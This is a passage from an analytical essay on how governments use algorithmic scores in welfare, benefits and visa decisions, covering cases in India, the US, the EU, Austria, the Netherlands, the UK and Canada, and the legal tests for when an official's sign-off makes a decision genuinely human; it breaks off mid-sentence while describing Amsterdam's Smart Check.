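The Indian state of Telangana has used a system called Samagra Vedika to decide who should receive subsidised food. It links records from different government databases to determine facts about each household, such as whether it owns a car. Linking records by name and address can easily confuse two people, and a poor family wrongly identified as owning a car can lose its ration card.

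Gilman cites a journalist's investigation which found that welfare algorithms in India had wrongly listed slum dwellers as car owners and exaggerated the incomes of poor widows. People who lost their benefits had to prove they were entitled to them, and even when they did, officials often preferred the algorithm's answer. This is worse than a failure to check, because the officials had evidence of the error in front of them.

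In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to verify in the field about 1.9 million cards cancelled since 2014, after campaigners complained that the state had cancelled cards without visiting the families. By July, officials had dealt with about 206,000 requests for review and found about 15,500 of the applicants eligible, or 7.5 percent.

That percentage is far lower than in Michigan or the UK, but it does not show that Telangana's original decisions were better. The state had received fewer than 500,000 requests by then, so most cancelled cards had not led to a request. Some families may have moved, died out or known that they no longer qualified, and others may never have heard about the review. The state's own officials also decided who was eligible. Even 7.5 percent of cases on this scale means that many people went without food they were entitled to.

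### Tools to find food stamp errors in the United States

US states are adopting AI to check applications to SNAP, the federal food stamp programme, for possible mistakes before paying. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reported on 30 November that they were spending millions of dollars on untested systems. The Trump administration's stricter rules impose financial penalties on states that make too many payment errors.

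Checking before payment has a clear advantage over what Michigan did. If a caseworker sees that an applicant has entered a monthly wage as weekly pay, a phone call can settle it, and the applicant doesn't end up with a debt years later. The tools could also find applicants who would otherwise get too little.

Much depends on what the caseworker does with the flag. He or she might check the documents on file, call the applicant, or send a letter asking for more proof. A letter takes the least effort and puts the burden on the applicant, who may lose the benefit by not answering in time. The penalties could make sending a letter more tempting, because the payment error rate counts people who receive the wrong amount but not eligible people the state wrongly turns away. An office could therefore lower its error rate by asking for so many documents that some eligible applicants give up.

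Because the tools are untested, caseworkers have no reliable figure for how often a flag is wrong. States could find out fairly easily, because they already re-examine a random sample of SNAP cases for payment errors and could compare the results with what the tool flagged and what the caseworker did. They also review a sample of refusals, which would show whether more eligible people were being refused.

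### Who has to prove what

In all four of the cases that somebody rechecked, the agency began with a suspicion and left the person to disprove it:

| Case | What the person had to show | What happened if the person did not |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | That a discrepancy was not fraud, within ten days | The system recorded fraud and the agency demanded money |
| Robodebt | What he or she had earned in each fortnight | The system used the average |
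| Telangana | That the household still qualified, after losing its card | The household stayed without subsidised food |
| UK child benefit | That the family lived in the UK, within a month | HMRC ended the benefit |

An agency has a reasonable argument for asking the claimant. People usually know where they live and what they earn, and the agency can't search every possible record. Joan Pryce could settle the question about her sister by sending one tenancy agreement, whereas the city would need much longer to trace the sister.

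The argument is weaker when the agency holds better evidence than the claimant. HMRC already had the payroll records that cleared 5,327 people, and Australian officials could have asked employers for payslips that recipients had thrown away. It is also weaker when the demand comes years after the event, or when the person has to answer without the disputed income.

The burden of proof also changes what an official's review can achieve. If the rule is that claimants who don't reply lose the benefit, even a careful official who finds an empty file has nothing to judge and will end the payments. If the agency has to prove its suspicion, the same empty file is a reason to keep paying or to investigate further. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that travel data should only start an enquiry, not determine eligibility. But for families who never replied, the data could end up determining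 the outcome.

### Why appeals undercount errors

Agencies sometimes point to a low number of appeals as a sign that their decisions are sound. Michigan shows how misleading this can be, because its review covered the findings that people had not appealed. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) puts the number that the agency overturned at 43,928. Another 4,955 fraud cases from the same period had been through an appeal. Even if every one of those appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about one in ten of the wrong findings:

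4,955 ÷ (4,955 + 43,928) = 0.10

People in Michigan had 30 days to appeal, but Gilman reports that the vast majority learned of the finding only after the deadline. The agency often sent letters to the wrong address or did not send them at all, and it left more than 90 percent of calls to its help line unanswered. Others may have known about the finding but thought they could not win, or found it easier to pay.

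The success rate of appeals is also a poor substitute for an error rate. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41 percent of the Michigan agency's decisions they reviewed, on all subjects. People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, which would make the agency look worse than it is, or they may be better at paperwork. The agency also noted that hearings often brought out facts it had not known. A reversal can therefore mean that an official made a sensible decision on an incomplete file.

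Complaints can be just as uninformative. HMRC saw no increase in complaints about child benefit during the autumn when it wrongly stopped thousands of payments. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. Calls to its phone lines were a better warning, rising from about 130 in a week in mid-September to more than 3,200 in a week at the end of October.

An agency that relies on appeals will learn about some of the people it treated too harshly, but about almost none of its mistakes in the claimant's favour. Someone who receives too much has little reason to ask for a review, so an official who wrongly clears a flagged case will probably never hear about it.

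### Whether the failures came from removing officials

Defenders of official sign-off can fairly point out that several of these failures began when an agency took people out of the process. Michigan dismissed its investigators, Australia dropped the enquiries that staff had previously made, and HMRC replaced experienced staff and postponed the check they used to do. On this view, these cases are evidence against automation without officials, but little evidence against a score that an official reviews properly.

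The UK figures partly support this, since the postponed check would have spared thousands of families. Michigan's figures are also consistent with it, but they cannot show how many accusations the investigators stopped.

Critics can reply that officials were involved in many of the errors anyway. Investigators had handled about 9,900 of Michigan's wrong findings. HMRC staff carried out all the UK suspensions, and officials in India reportedly stood by the algorithm when people brought proof that it was wrong. In each case, the agency could truthfully have said that a person was involved.

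The critics have strong evidence that an official's presence is not enough, but they don't show that review is useless. The better checks differed from the worse ones mostly in that the official obtained information the computer had not used. This was the payroll record in the UK pilot, and weekly wages or a conversation with the claimant in Michigan's recheck. An investigator who looked again at the same quarterly average had little chance of finding the mistake.

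An official is not always needed to get that information. HMRC's simplified payroll check restored many payments automatically, and a computer could have run something like it before the suspensions. The original check took more judgment, because a payroll record can belong to someone who draws a pension from a former employer or works abroad for an international company. HMRC's mistake was to conclude that if its temporary staff could not do the original check, it could suspend the payments first and check later.

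## When the law treats a signed decision as automated

HMRC maintained that its child benefit suspensions were not automated, because staff made each one by hand. In the EU, this distinction has legal consequences. A public body there needs specific legal authority to take a serious decision about someone by computer alone, and the person gets extra rights. These rules may not apply if an official takes a real part in the decision, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much an official must do for a decision not to count as automated.

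### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.

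Public bodies mostly need the third exception, since a benefit claimant has no contract with the agency and can rarely refuse consent. The GDPR's preamble mentions that such a law may allow automated decisions for monitoring fraud and tax evasion. Germany's Fiscal Code, for example, lets tax offices issue some assessments entirely by computer.

When Article 22 applies, the agency has to tell people about the automated decision and give them meaningful information about how it works. They can ask for a person to step in, give their side of the case and contest the result. The agency also faces tighter limits on using sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. If a court finds that a signed decision was really automated, the agency may be able to keep using its score, but it may need a new law, better explanations and a proper route to a human reviewer.

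### The SCHUFA ruling

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a private company that calculates how likely people in Germany are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

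The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden. That court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

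The Court answered yes in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. Article 22 has three conditions, and the Court found that the score met each of them:

1. **There is a decision.** The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability about a person.
2. **It is based solely on automated processing.** A computer produced the score.
3. **It has a legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

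The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 then covers the score even if a bank employee is involved later, because nobody was involved in calculating it. The Court feared that companies could otherwise avoid the rule by calling the score mere preparation.

The ruling also settled an older dispute about whether Article 22 is only a right that people have to invoke. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) explains that the Court confirmed Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, with exceptions. An agency can therefore break the rule even if nobody complains.

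The Court did not say how strongly a bank must draw on a score for the score to count as a decision. According to a comment by Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal analysis site, the finding that the score was a decision rested on facts about how banks behaved. The Court took these facts from the Wiesbaden judges and did not examine any loan files. A high rate of refusals after low scores also does not necessarily mean that banks draw strongly on the score, because a bank that checked every applicant independently might often reach the same answer.

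Unlike SCHUFA's customers, a public office that acts on its own score holds both the score and the file. A claimant therefore knows whom to ask for an explanation, which weakens one of the Court's reasons. But the claimant would still lose the extra rights if the office could treat the score as preparation and the signature as a human decision. Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's highest administrative court had to decide whether the Court's reasoning covered such an office.

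### The Austrian job-seeker score

The Austrian public employment service developed a system called AMAS to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. It used age, gender, nationality group, education, health limitations, caring duties, occupation, career history, the local labour market and length of unemployment. It then placed each person in a group with high, medium or low chances. People in the low group could still get 90 to 95 percent of support measures, but not expensive specialised training.

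An adviser had to discuss the result with the job seeker and make the final decision about which group to assign. The service planned to make the system compulsory for advisers from January 2021, but in August 2020 the data protection authority banned it from that date unless the service could show a proper legal basis. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but objected that outsiders could not enforce those guidelines and that advisers with shorter interviews might routinely adopt the computer's result.

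The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It held that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention. If advisers routinely adopted the score, the service would be failing to enforce its own rules, which the court regarded as a separate matter.

The higher court rejected this reasoning in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). It applied SCHUFA to the employment service's own score and held that the system could fall under Article 22 even if advisers made the final decision. The instructions and training might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive.

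Suppose an adviser interviews 100 job seekers, asks each about debts, housing and motivation, and leaves 97 of them in the group the computer chose. The interviews suggest that the adviser takes a real part in the decision, but with so few changes, the score may still determine it. To find out, a court would need to know what the adviser considered besides the score and how much that affected the decision.

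The lower court had made no such findings, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back. The referral back was a serious risk for the employment service, because the judges saw nothing in its governing law that would authorise an automated decision of this kind.

In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the service. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the safeguards that persuaded it:

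- A personal interview always came before the adviser's assessment.
- Advisers could see an explanation of the result and ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible.
- They were allowed, and sometimes obliged, to depart from the score, and the system could not overwrite their corrections.
- The service monitored changes so that it could step in if advisers accepted results routinely.
- Job seekers could complain to an ombudsman in each office.

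The court found no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite these rules. Its reasoning, as reported, relies mainly on instructions and controls. But the system had never been compulsory across the country, so there was no nationwide record of how advisers used it under normal pressure. The Polish job centres show why such records matter, since clerks there could also change the computer's result but hardly ever did.

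Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the judges did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still try an extraordinary one. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had deleted everything connected with AMAS in 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million, and would not revive the system despite winning.

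The SCHUFA test is now well established in Austria. In a private credit scoring case, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) repeated that a score can meet Article 22's requirement of a significant effect when it plays a decisive role in someone else's decision.

### Selecting cases for a check in the Netherlands

The Dutch data protection authority had to decide whether the ruling also covers software that only selects people for a check. It advised that agencies may use such software without a specific law if they first examine and deal with the risk of discrimination, and if a meaningful human review follows (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). In a later letter to the tax administration, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), it added that agencies must regularly check whether discrimination still occurs.

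In a letter published by the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the Dutch government accepted that, under SCHUFA, a decision can count as automated even if a person takes the final step. It also noted an important condition, that any consequences for the person begin only after the human review.

An agency that stops payments before reviewing the case, as HMRC did, would find the condition hard to meet. It is easier to meet when an official opens the file before anyone contacts the claimant. But the SyRI ruling on risk reports shows that the consequences may begin before any official acts.

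### What regulators count as meaningful involvement

The EU's data protection authorities set out the basic criteria in joint guidelines in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a computer's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

The Dutch data protection authority has turned this into practical guidance. Its draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), drew on the European guidelines, research, some court decisions and its staff's experience. Under the final version of July 2025, the person reviewing a case should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful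 human intervention*.

An official who only looks again at the same averaged wages, as in Michigan, would probably not meet this criterion, however long the review takes. Joan Pryce's official, who writes to ask about the second adult, would clearly meet it.

In its guidance on AI, the UK regulator similarly expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority to override it. None of these criteria includes a minimum time per case or a minimum override rate.

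The law can also classify the system instead of judging the official's part in each decision. *Art. 22 DSGVO als Show-Stopper für KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a slide deck from the German public-sector network NEGZ, describes a Schleswig-Holstein law that requires authorities to label a system as an assistant, a delegated decision-maker or an autonomous one. For the two higher levels, people can demand a free human review within a month. If the complaint succeeds, a person has to make a new decision. People then don't have to prove that an official merely signed, but much depends on whether the authority chose the right label.

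### The UK's change of course

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that took effect in February 2026. These generally allow organisations to make significant decisions by computer alone, provided that they tell the person affected, let that person respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Tight restrictions remain for decisions that use specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

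The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can make regulations about what does or does not count as meaningful.

A UK agency may now often automate a decision lawfully, so less depends on an official's signature. The agency might therefore have less reason to pretend that an official decided. It might also have less reason to involve an official before the decision, because the right to human intervention can apply afterwards, when a claimant may already have lost money. Privacy International complained under the old Article 22 that the Home Office may be using its tools to make solely automated decisions. UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have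 to follow it.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats certain AI systems as high-risk and imposes duties on their developers and users, whether decisions are solely automated or an official signs each one. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. They also include systems that assess the risk posed by people entering the EU and systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits.

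The Act leaves two large gaps in its coverage of the systems agencies use to sort cases. Its list omits ordinary tax administration, so these duties would generally not apply to a score that selects tax returns for audit. Its definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a matching programme could fall outside the Act and still harm a claimant as much as a trained model could.

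The Act has an exemption for preparatory tasks, but it does not apply to a listed system that profiles people. So if the Act covers a system that scores Joan's personal circumstances, the city cannot avoid the duties by arguing that the score only prepares the work for the official who opens her file.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 names explicitly. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

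These duties address some of the weaknesses in the Home Office's tag review tool, where reviewers could not correct the harm score. But they mostly concern what an official can do. An on-screen warning about automation bias would help show compliance even if it changed no one's decisions. The Act does not require an agency to show that its officials catch a certain share of errors.

The duties for benefit and migration systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendment that EU lawmakers negotiated in 2026 moves the date to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use when the duties start, unless the design changes significantly. Many existing scoring systems could therefore run for several more years before Article 14 covers them.

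### Hits on travellers

EU travel rules are more specific about what an official must do after a hit. Under the law that set up ETIAS, the planned travel authorisation system, an application with no hits is approved automatically. If there is a hit, staff at a central unit in Frontex first check whether the data belong to the applicant. If they confirm the hit, a national office processes the application manually.

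The official's discretion depends on the kind of hit. It is smallest when the applicant is under an EU-wide alert refusing entry, which is an existing decision about that person. The official must then refuse the authorisation, so the law itself makes the official's part a formality. Discretion is greatest when the hit comes from the profiling rules, which only show that the applicant resembles other travellers. The official must then assess the individual risk and may never refuse automatically because of the hit.

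In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 ruling on airline passenger data, the Court of Justice explained what an individual review involves. EU countries compare this data with databases and risk criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, staff reviewing the matches found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison were false positives.

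The Court required more than the presence of a reviewer. Countries must give staff clear and precise rules for the review, including objective criteria for telling a sound match from a false one, and staff must document their work. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the assessment criteria without human intervention. If nobody can tell why the program picked out a passenger, it is hard for the reviewer to check the result or for the passenger to challenge it. Officials who checked Dutch childcare benefit applications were in a similar position to the reviewer.

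### Canada and the United States

Canadian courts have mostly asked whether a decision was reasonable, rather than whether it was automated. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an officer had refused a work permit after using Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that brings together information from visa applications. The applicant objected to the use of the software. The Federal Court held that an officer had made the decision, and that what mattered was whether it was reasonable on the record, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used".

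The Canadian approach helps applicants because they don't have to prove how much the software influenced the officer. A court can set a refusal aside if the reasons ignore important evidence. But the court reviews one file at a time, so a refusal can look reasonable even if the officer signed hundreds like it without reading them. An applicant who knows nothing about the tool can also hardly show that it caused a mistake.

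In the United States, the constitutional right to due process protects people when the government takes away a benefit to which they are entitled. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a welfare agency cut off someone's payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it set out three things to weigh when deciding how much process is due:

- how much the person stands to lose
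- how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

The Court decided in *Mathews* that the government could stop disability payments and hold the hearing afterward. American law may therefore allow an agency to act on a mistake and correct it later, but courts consider the risk of mistakes when they decide whether the agency's procedure is lawful. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge in Idaho found that a formula used to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities was so unreliable that it violated due process. Michigan's claimants also relied on due process.

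### An official who approves 97 percent

Suppose an official in a benefits office receives 1,000 recommendations to refuse claims. She spends two minutes on each and accepts 970. At that rate she reviews 210 cases in a seven-hour day and rejects about six of the recommendations. She can see the claimant's form, the score and the main reasons for the score, and her managers allow her to override the recommendation. She does not contact the claimants.

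| Test | What matters most | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | How strongly the outcome depends on the score | Probably automated |
| Austrian ruling of 2025 | Whether she takes a substantive part | Probably automated, as there is no interview |
| Dutch guidance | Whether she considers factors beyond the score | Doubtful |
| UK Act of 2025 | Whether her involvement is meaningful | Uncertain |
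| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether she is able to understand and override the output | Could comply |
| Canadian review | Whether each refusal is reasonable on its record | Depends on the file |
| US due process | The risk of error, what is at stake and the remedies | Depends on notice, hearings and accuracy |

Her 97 percent is close to the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA, so that test poses the greatest legal risk to her office. The office could answer that she would have refused the same claims without the score, but it would need evidence, such as a trial in which she judged similar files without seeing the score. Under Article 14, by contrast, the office could point to the override button, her training and the explanation on her screen. The office could therefore meet its oversight duty under the AI Act and still break Article 22 if no law authorised an automated decision.

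If she spent 30 minutes on each case, telephoned the claimant and still accepted 97 percent, she would probably satisfy the regulators' criteria, and the Austrian court's reasoning would support her. The SCHUFA test is harder to apply. The score would not determine the result if her calls independently confirmed what it suggested, but it might still be decisive if she let it settle every doubtful case.

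Two minutes could also be enough. If the recommendation is to refuse a second claim because the same person has already received the money, she may only have to compare two records. She would have far more to check if the recommendation is to refuse a claimant for resembling people who committed fraud.

The European tests give the same result whether her 30 rejections were the right ones or picked at random. An American court weighing the risk of error would have a reason to ask which they were, but no one could answer unless the office had rechecked a sample of her decisions.

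## Redesigning the sign-off, moving the check or dropping the score

Reformers disagree about what to do with an office like this one, where an official spends two minutes on each recommendation and nobody knows whether her 30 rejections were the right ones. Some would change her work so that she catches more errors. Green would require the agency to show that its officials can oversee a tool before the agency uses it. Amnesty International and other campaigners want welfare offices to stop scoring people for fraud.

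### Changing how officials work

Those who want to keep and improve the sign-off think an official can be a real safeguard if the agency designs the task properly. Green doubts that better design can solve the whole problem, but thinks it would probably help and wants experiments to measure how much.

An agency could start by requiring officials to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it. US tax classifiers already work under such a rule, though we don't know whether it has made their choices more accurate. But officials may paste in standard text. Chinook, the spreadsheet tool that Canadian visa officers use, includes a generator that helps them write reasons for refusals. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Cassandra Fultz says she routinely sees refusals that mention only an unsuitable purpose of travel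 and ignore the applicant's evidence. An official who decides 210 cases in a seven-hour day would spend half the day writing reasons at one minute per case. Without more staff, the rule would probably produce more standard text.

Officials could also judge each file before the score appears. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a provisional decision first. The agency would then have a record of how often officials change their minds after seeing the score, and it could recheck a sample to find out whether they were right to. But officials who have already decided may defend their decision, as child welfare workers in Colorado tended to do. If the agency hides the score altogether, as the UK benefits department does, officials can't use it to correct their reading of a file.

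A more direct test is to slip in cases where the agency knows the recommendation is wrong. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. We know of no benefits, tax or migration agency that has published such a test of its officials. If an official catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is that she catches 75 percent of similar real ones, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. If the staff of a whole office catch 150 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 68 to 81 percent.

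The agency would have to write believable files and make sure that no planted decision reached a real person. It could plant only the mistakes it had thought of. Michigan's unemployment agency considered averaged wages good evidence, so it probably would not have planted them as an error.

Adding randomly chosen cases to those the score selects is the best established of these measures. The UK benefits department does this for benefit advances, and German law requires it of tax offices. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) recommended it for re-examinations of Dutch welfare claims, to prevent tunnel vision among investigators and to stop a model from learning only from the cases it selected. Such a sample mainly tests the score, so testing the officials would also require someone else to check their decisions.

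Protecting officials' time for review is the most expensive measure. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations takes about 33 hours at two minutes each and 167 hours at ten. Training and written instructions cost less, but according to Green they don't eliminate automation bias. Neither time nor training would have helped the Home Office's tag reviewers, because they had no authority to correct the harm score.

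Green also objects that nobody has defined successful oversight. Agencies adopt scores for consistency and keep officials for flexibility, so every override serves one aim and undermines the other. A redesigned office could partly answer this by counting the wrong decisions that remain after sign-off. It would be harder to answer the objection that all these measures, except random selection, begin when an official opens a case. Those measures do not help a claimant whose payments stopped earlier, or correct mistakes in claims that nobody opens.

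### Canada's sorting of visitor visa applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has tried to deal with this by letting the computer approve part of a visitor visa application but never refuse one or recommend a refusal. The department began sorting applications from China and India this way in 2018, and in January 2022 it extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC 2022).

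A report by a committee of the Canadian House of Commons describes three stages:

1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out complex applications, such as those from people with a criminal conviction. An officer reviews these in full.
2. A model trained on thousands of officers' past decisions sorts the remaining applications into three tiers by complexity.
3. The system automatically approves the eligibility of applicants in the simplest tier. Officers assess the other two tiers in the usual way.

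An officer still has to decide whether applicants in the simplest tier are admissible, which includes security and criminal checks. The officer then makes the final decision and can reconsider eligibility. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing, lists certain people whom Canada had approved for a visit in the past ten years as an example of applicants in this tier. The department found it could assess eligibility 87 percent faster in simple cases.

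Mistakes in this system have different effects from those in Michigan. If the computer wrongly approves someone's eligibility, Canada may admit a visitor it should have refused. If it wrongly rates a simple application as complex, the applicant may wait longer, but the officer who reads the file has no recommended refusal to endorse. In another Canadian system, a computer gives final approval to some electronic travel authorisations with no officer involved, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

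The department also limits what officers know. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's impact assessment for the visa system, under which officers do not learn the sorting rules or receive the system's analysis of a file. For another of its tools, which uses only hand-written rules, IRCC (2023) trains officers not to let the sorting influence them and tells them in the manual that the groups are administrative and give no guidance on risk.

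An officer who receives a file with eligibility already approved can probably still infer that the system considered it simple. Chinook can also show officers "risk indicators" and "local word flags", which come from users' requests, not from the sorting model. In 2021, officers refused 42 percent of the visitor visa applications they processed with Chinook, compared with an average of 26 percent. As the committee pointed out, the average includes applications from people already in Canada, so we can't attribute the difference to Chinook. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, a lawyer interviewed by New Canadian Media, believes that a high-risk flag makes officers look for reasons to refuse, though she has seen such flags in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. She also cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application.

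To check the automatic approvals, officers review 10 percent of the applications in the simplest tier each day and compare their conclusions with the system's. Suppose the system approves the eligibility of 10,000 applicants, and officers recheck 1,000 of them and find 20 they would have turned down. The department can then estimate that about 200 of the approvals were mistaken, including about 180 that nobody rechecked.

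This is a better check than most of the agencies in earlier sections are known to carry out, but it covers only approvals, so it would not find simple applications that the system wrongly rated as complex. It also compares the system with officers' judgment, which the model was trained on. If officers used to be too suspicious of applicants from one region, the model could repeat their mistake and still match their judgment in the daily check. Witnesses warned the committee about this, and the committee called for a mandatory independent assessment of the department's tools.

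### What Canada published and what applicants understood

Canadian departments have to complete an impact assessment for systems that make or recommend decisions about people. The visa assessment was published on 21 January 2022, according to IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question. That was three days before the department announced the extension to all countries, but more than three years after it started using the system.

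The assessment is mostly a questionnaire, and only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a longer written answer. The system scored level 2 of 4, meaning a moderate and reversible impact, and the department rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none. The department reported testing for bias and logging overrides, but it has not published many of the supporting documents. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the department also keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud.

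The National Research Council, a federal research body, had reviewed the system in 2018. Its reviewers praised the choice of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions. They also suggested trying more complicated models, but the department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. The review dealt mainly with how the department had built the model, not with how officers decided. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review also predates Canada's directive on automated decisions and does not cover everything in it.

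Das and colleagues compared these documents with more than 3,200 Reddit posts from five forums about Canadian immigration. About 5 percent of the posts fell into groups specific to visitor visas. In those posts, applicants compared cases to try to work out what officers wanted. One described a friend who had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported C$1,500 for the stop. An officer refused the application, partly because of insufficient funds. Others asked whether holding a US visa would speed up their application, or worried that their parents would not arrive before a baby was born.

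The study can't show that the sorting caused any of these refusals or delays, because people with problems are more likely to post and an officer made every refusal. But Das and colleagues make a good case that the documents explain the system to auditors but not to applicants, and that a long wait can do harm even if the visa eventually arrives. The department told New Canadian Media that its tools do not make or alter decisions and that refused applicants receive written reasons. Applicants can ask the department to reconsider, but according to Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, they have no formal way to challenge how the system classified them.

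Canada's approach requires an officer's time for every refusal and a daily recheck of approvals, but it ensures that nobody gets a refusal proposed by a computer. The main remaining problem is unequal speed. An earlier approval can make an application count as simple, so someone whom an officer once wrongly refused may also miss the faster route the next time.

### Making the agency prove its case first

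Canada's reviewers examined the model, but Green proposes that agencies test the officials too. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

An agency could get the evidence from an experiment on closed cases whose facts it has established. Suppose officials working alone get 150 of 1,000 cases wrong, the tool alone gets 100 wrong, and officials who see the tool's recommendations get 120 wrong. Officials would then be more accurate with the tool than without it, but less accurate than the tool alone. This would support using the tool to help staff, but not the claim that staff correct its mistakes. Ugale, who supports using AI against fraud, similarly argues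 that pilots and audits should examine how people use a tool as well as whether its model is accurate.

Audits usually come after a system is in use, so they can stop a bad system only once it has been applied to people. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) found that a simple set of rules the Dutch education agency used from 2012 to 2023 to select students for checks had contributed to indirect discrimination. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a Dutch government audit, examined nine algorithms that public bodies were using and found that six did not meet its standards.

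Agencies describe their algorithms in public registers, but they don't have to prove there that anyone can oversee those algorithms. Research reviewed by de Troya and colleagues found that registers often contain too little information to be useful or are too technical for the public. Rotterdam's court of auditors could not tell who the city's register was for. Registers can still help somewhat inside an agency, because staff who fill them in must find out which systems the agency has and what the risks are.

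The strongest objection to Green's proposal is that a test's results apply only to the conditions in which it took place. Approval based on HMRC's child benefit pilot would have protected families only if it had required HMRC to keep the experienced staff and the early payroll check. Tools also change. ICE repeatedly altered its detention algorithm, and Canada's reviewers endorsed retraining the visa model every three months. An agency would need to repeat the test after important changes, which takes time and money, and staff would meanwhile keep using the old method, despite any faults it had.

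Public approval has a weakness in welfare, because most voters will never face a fraud investigation and might approve a tool that puts a heavy burden on the few who do. Amsterdam tested its tool extensively but gave those people little say.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city told reporters that more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

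The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that could show which characteristics had raised a score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, one investigator would check whether a flagged application needed an investigation, another would carry it out, and a third employee would make the decision. The city also planned instructions and training to prevent automation bias.

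Its data scientists trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city wanted every group to bear an equal share of wrong flags:

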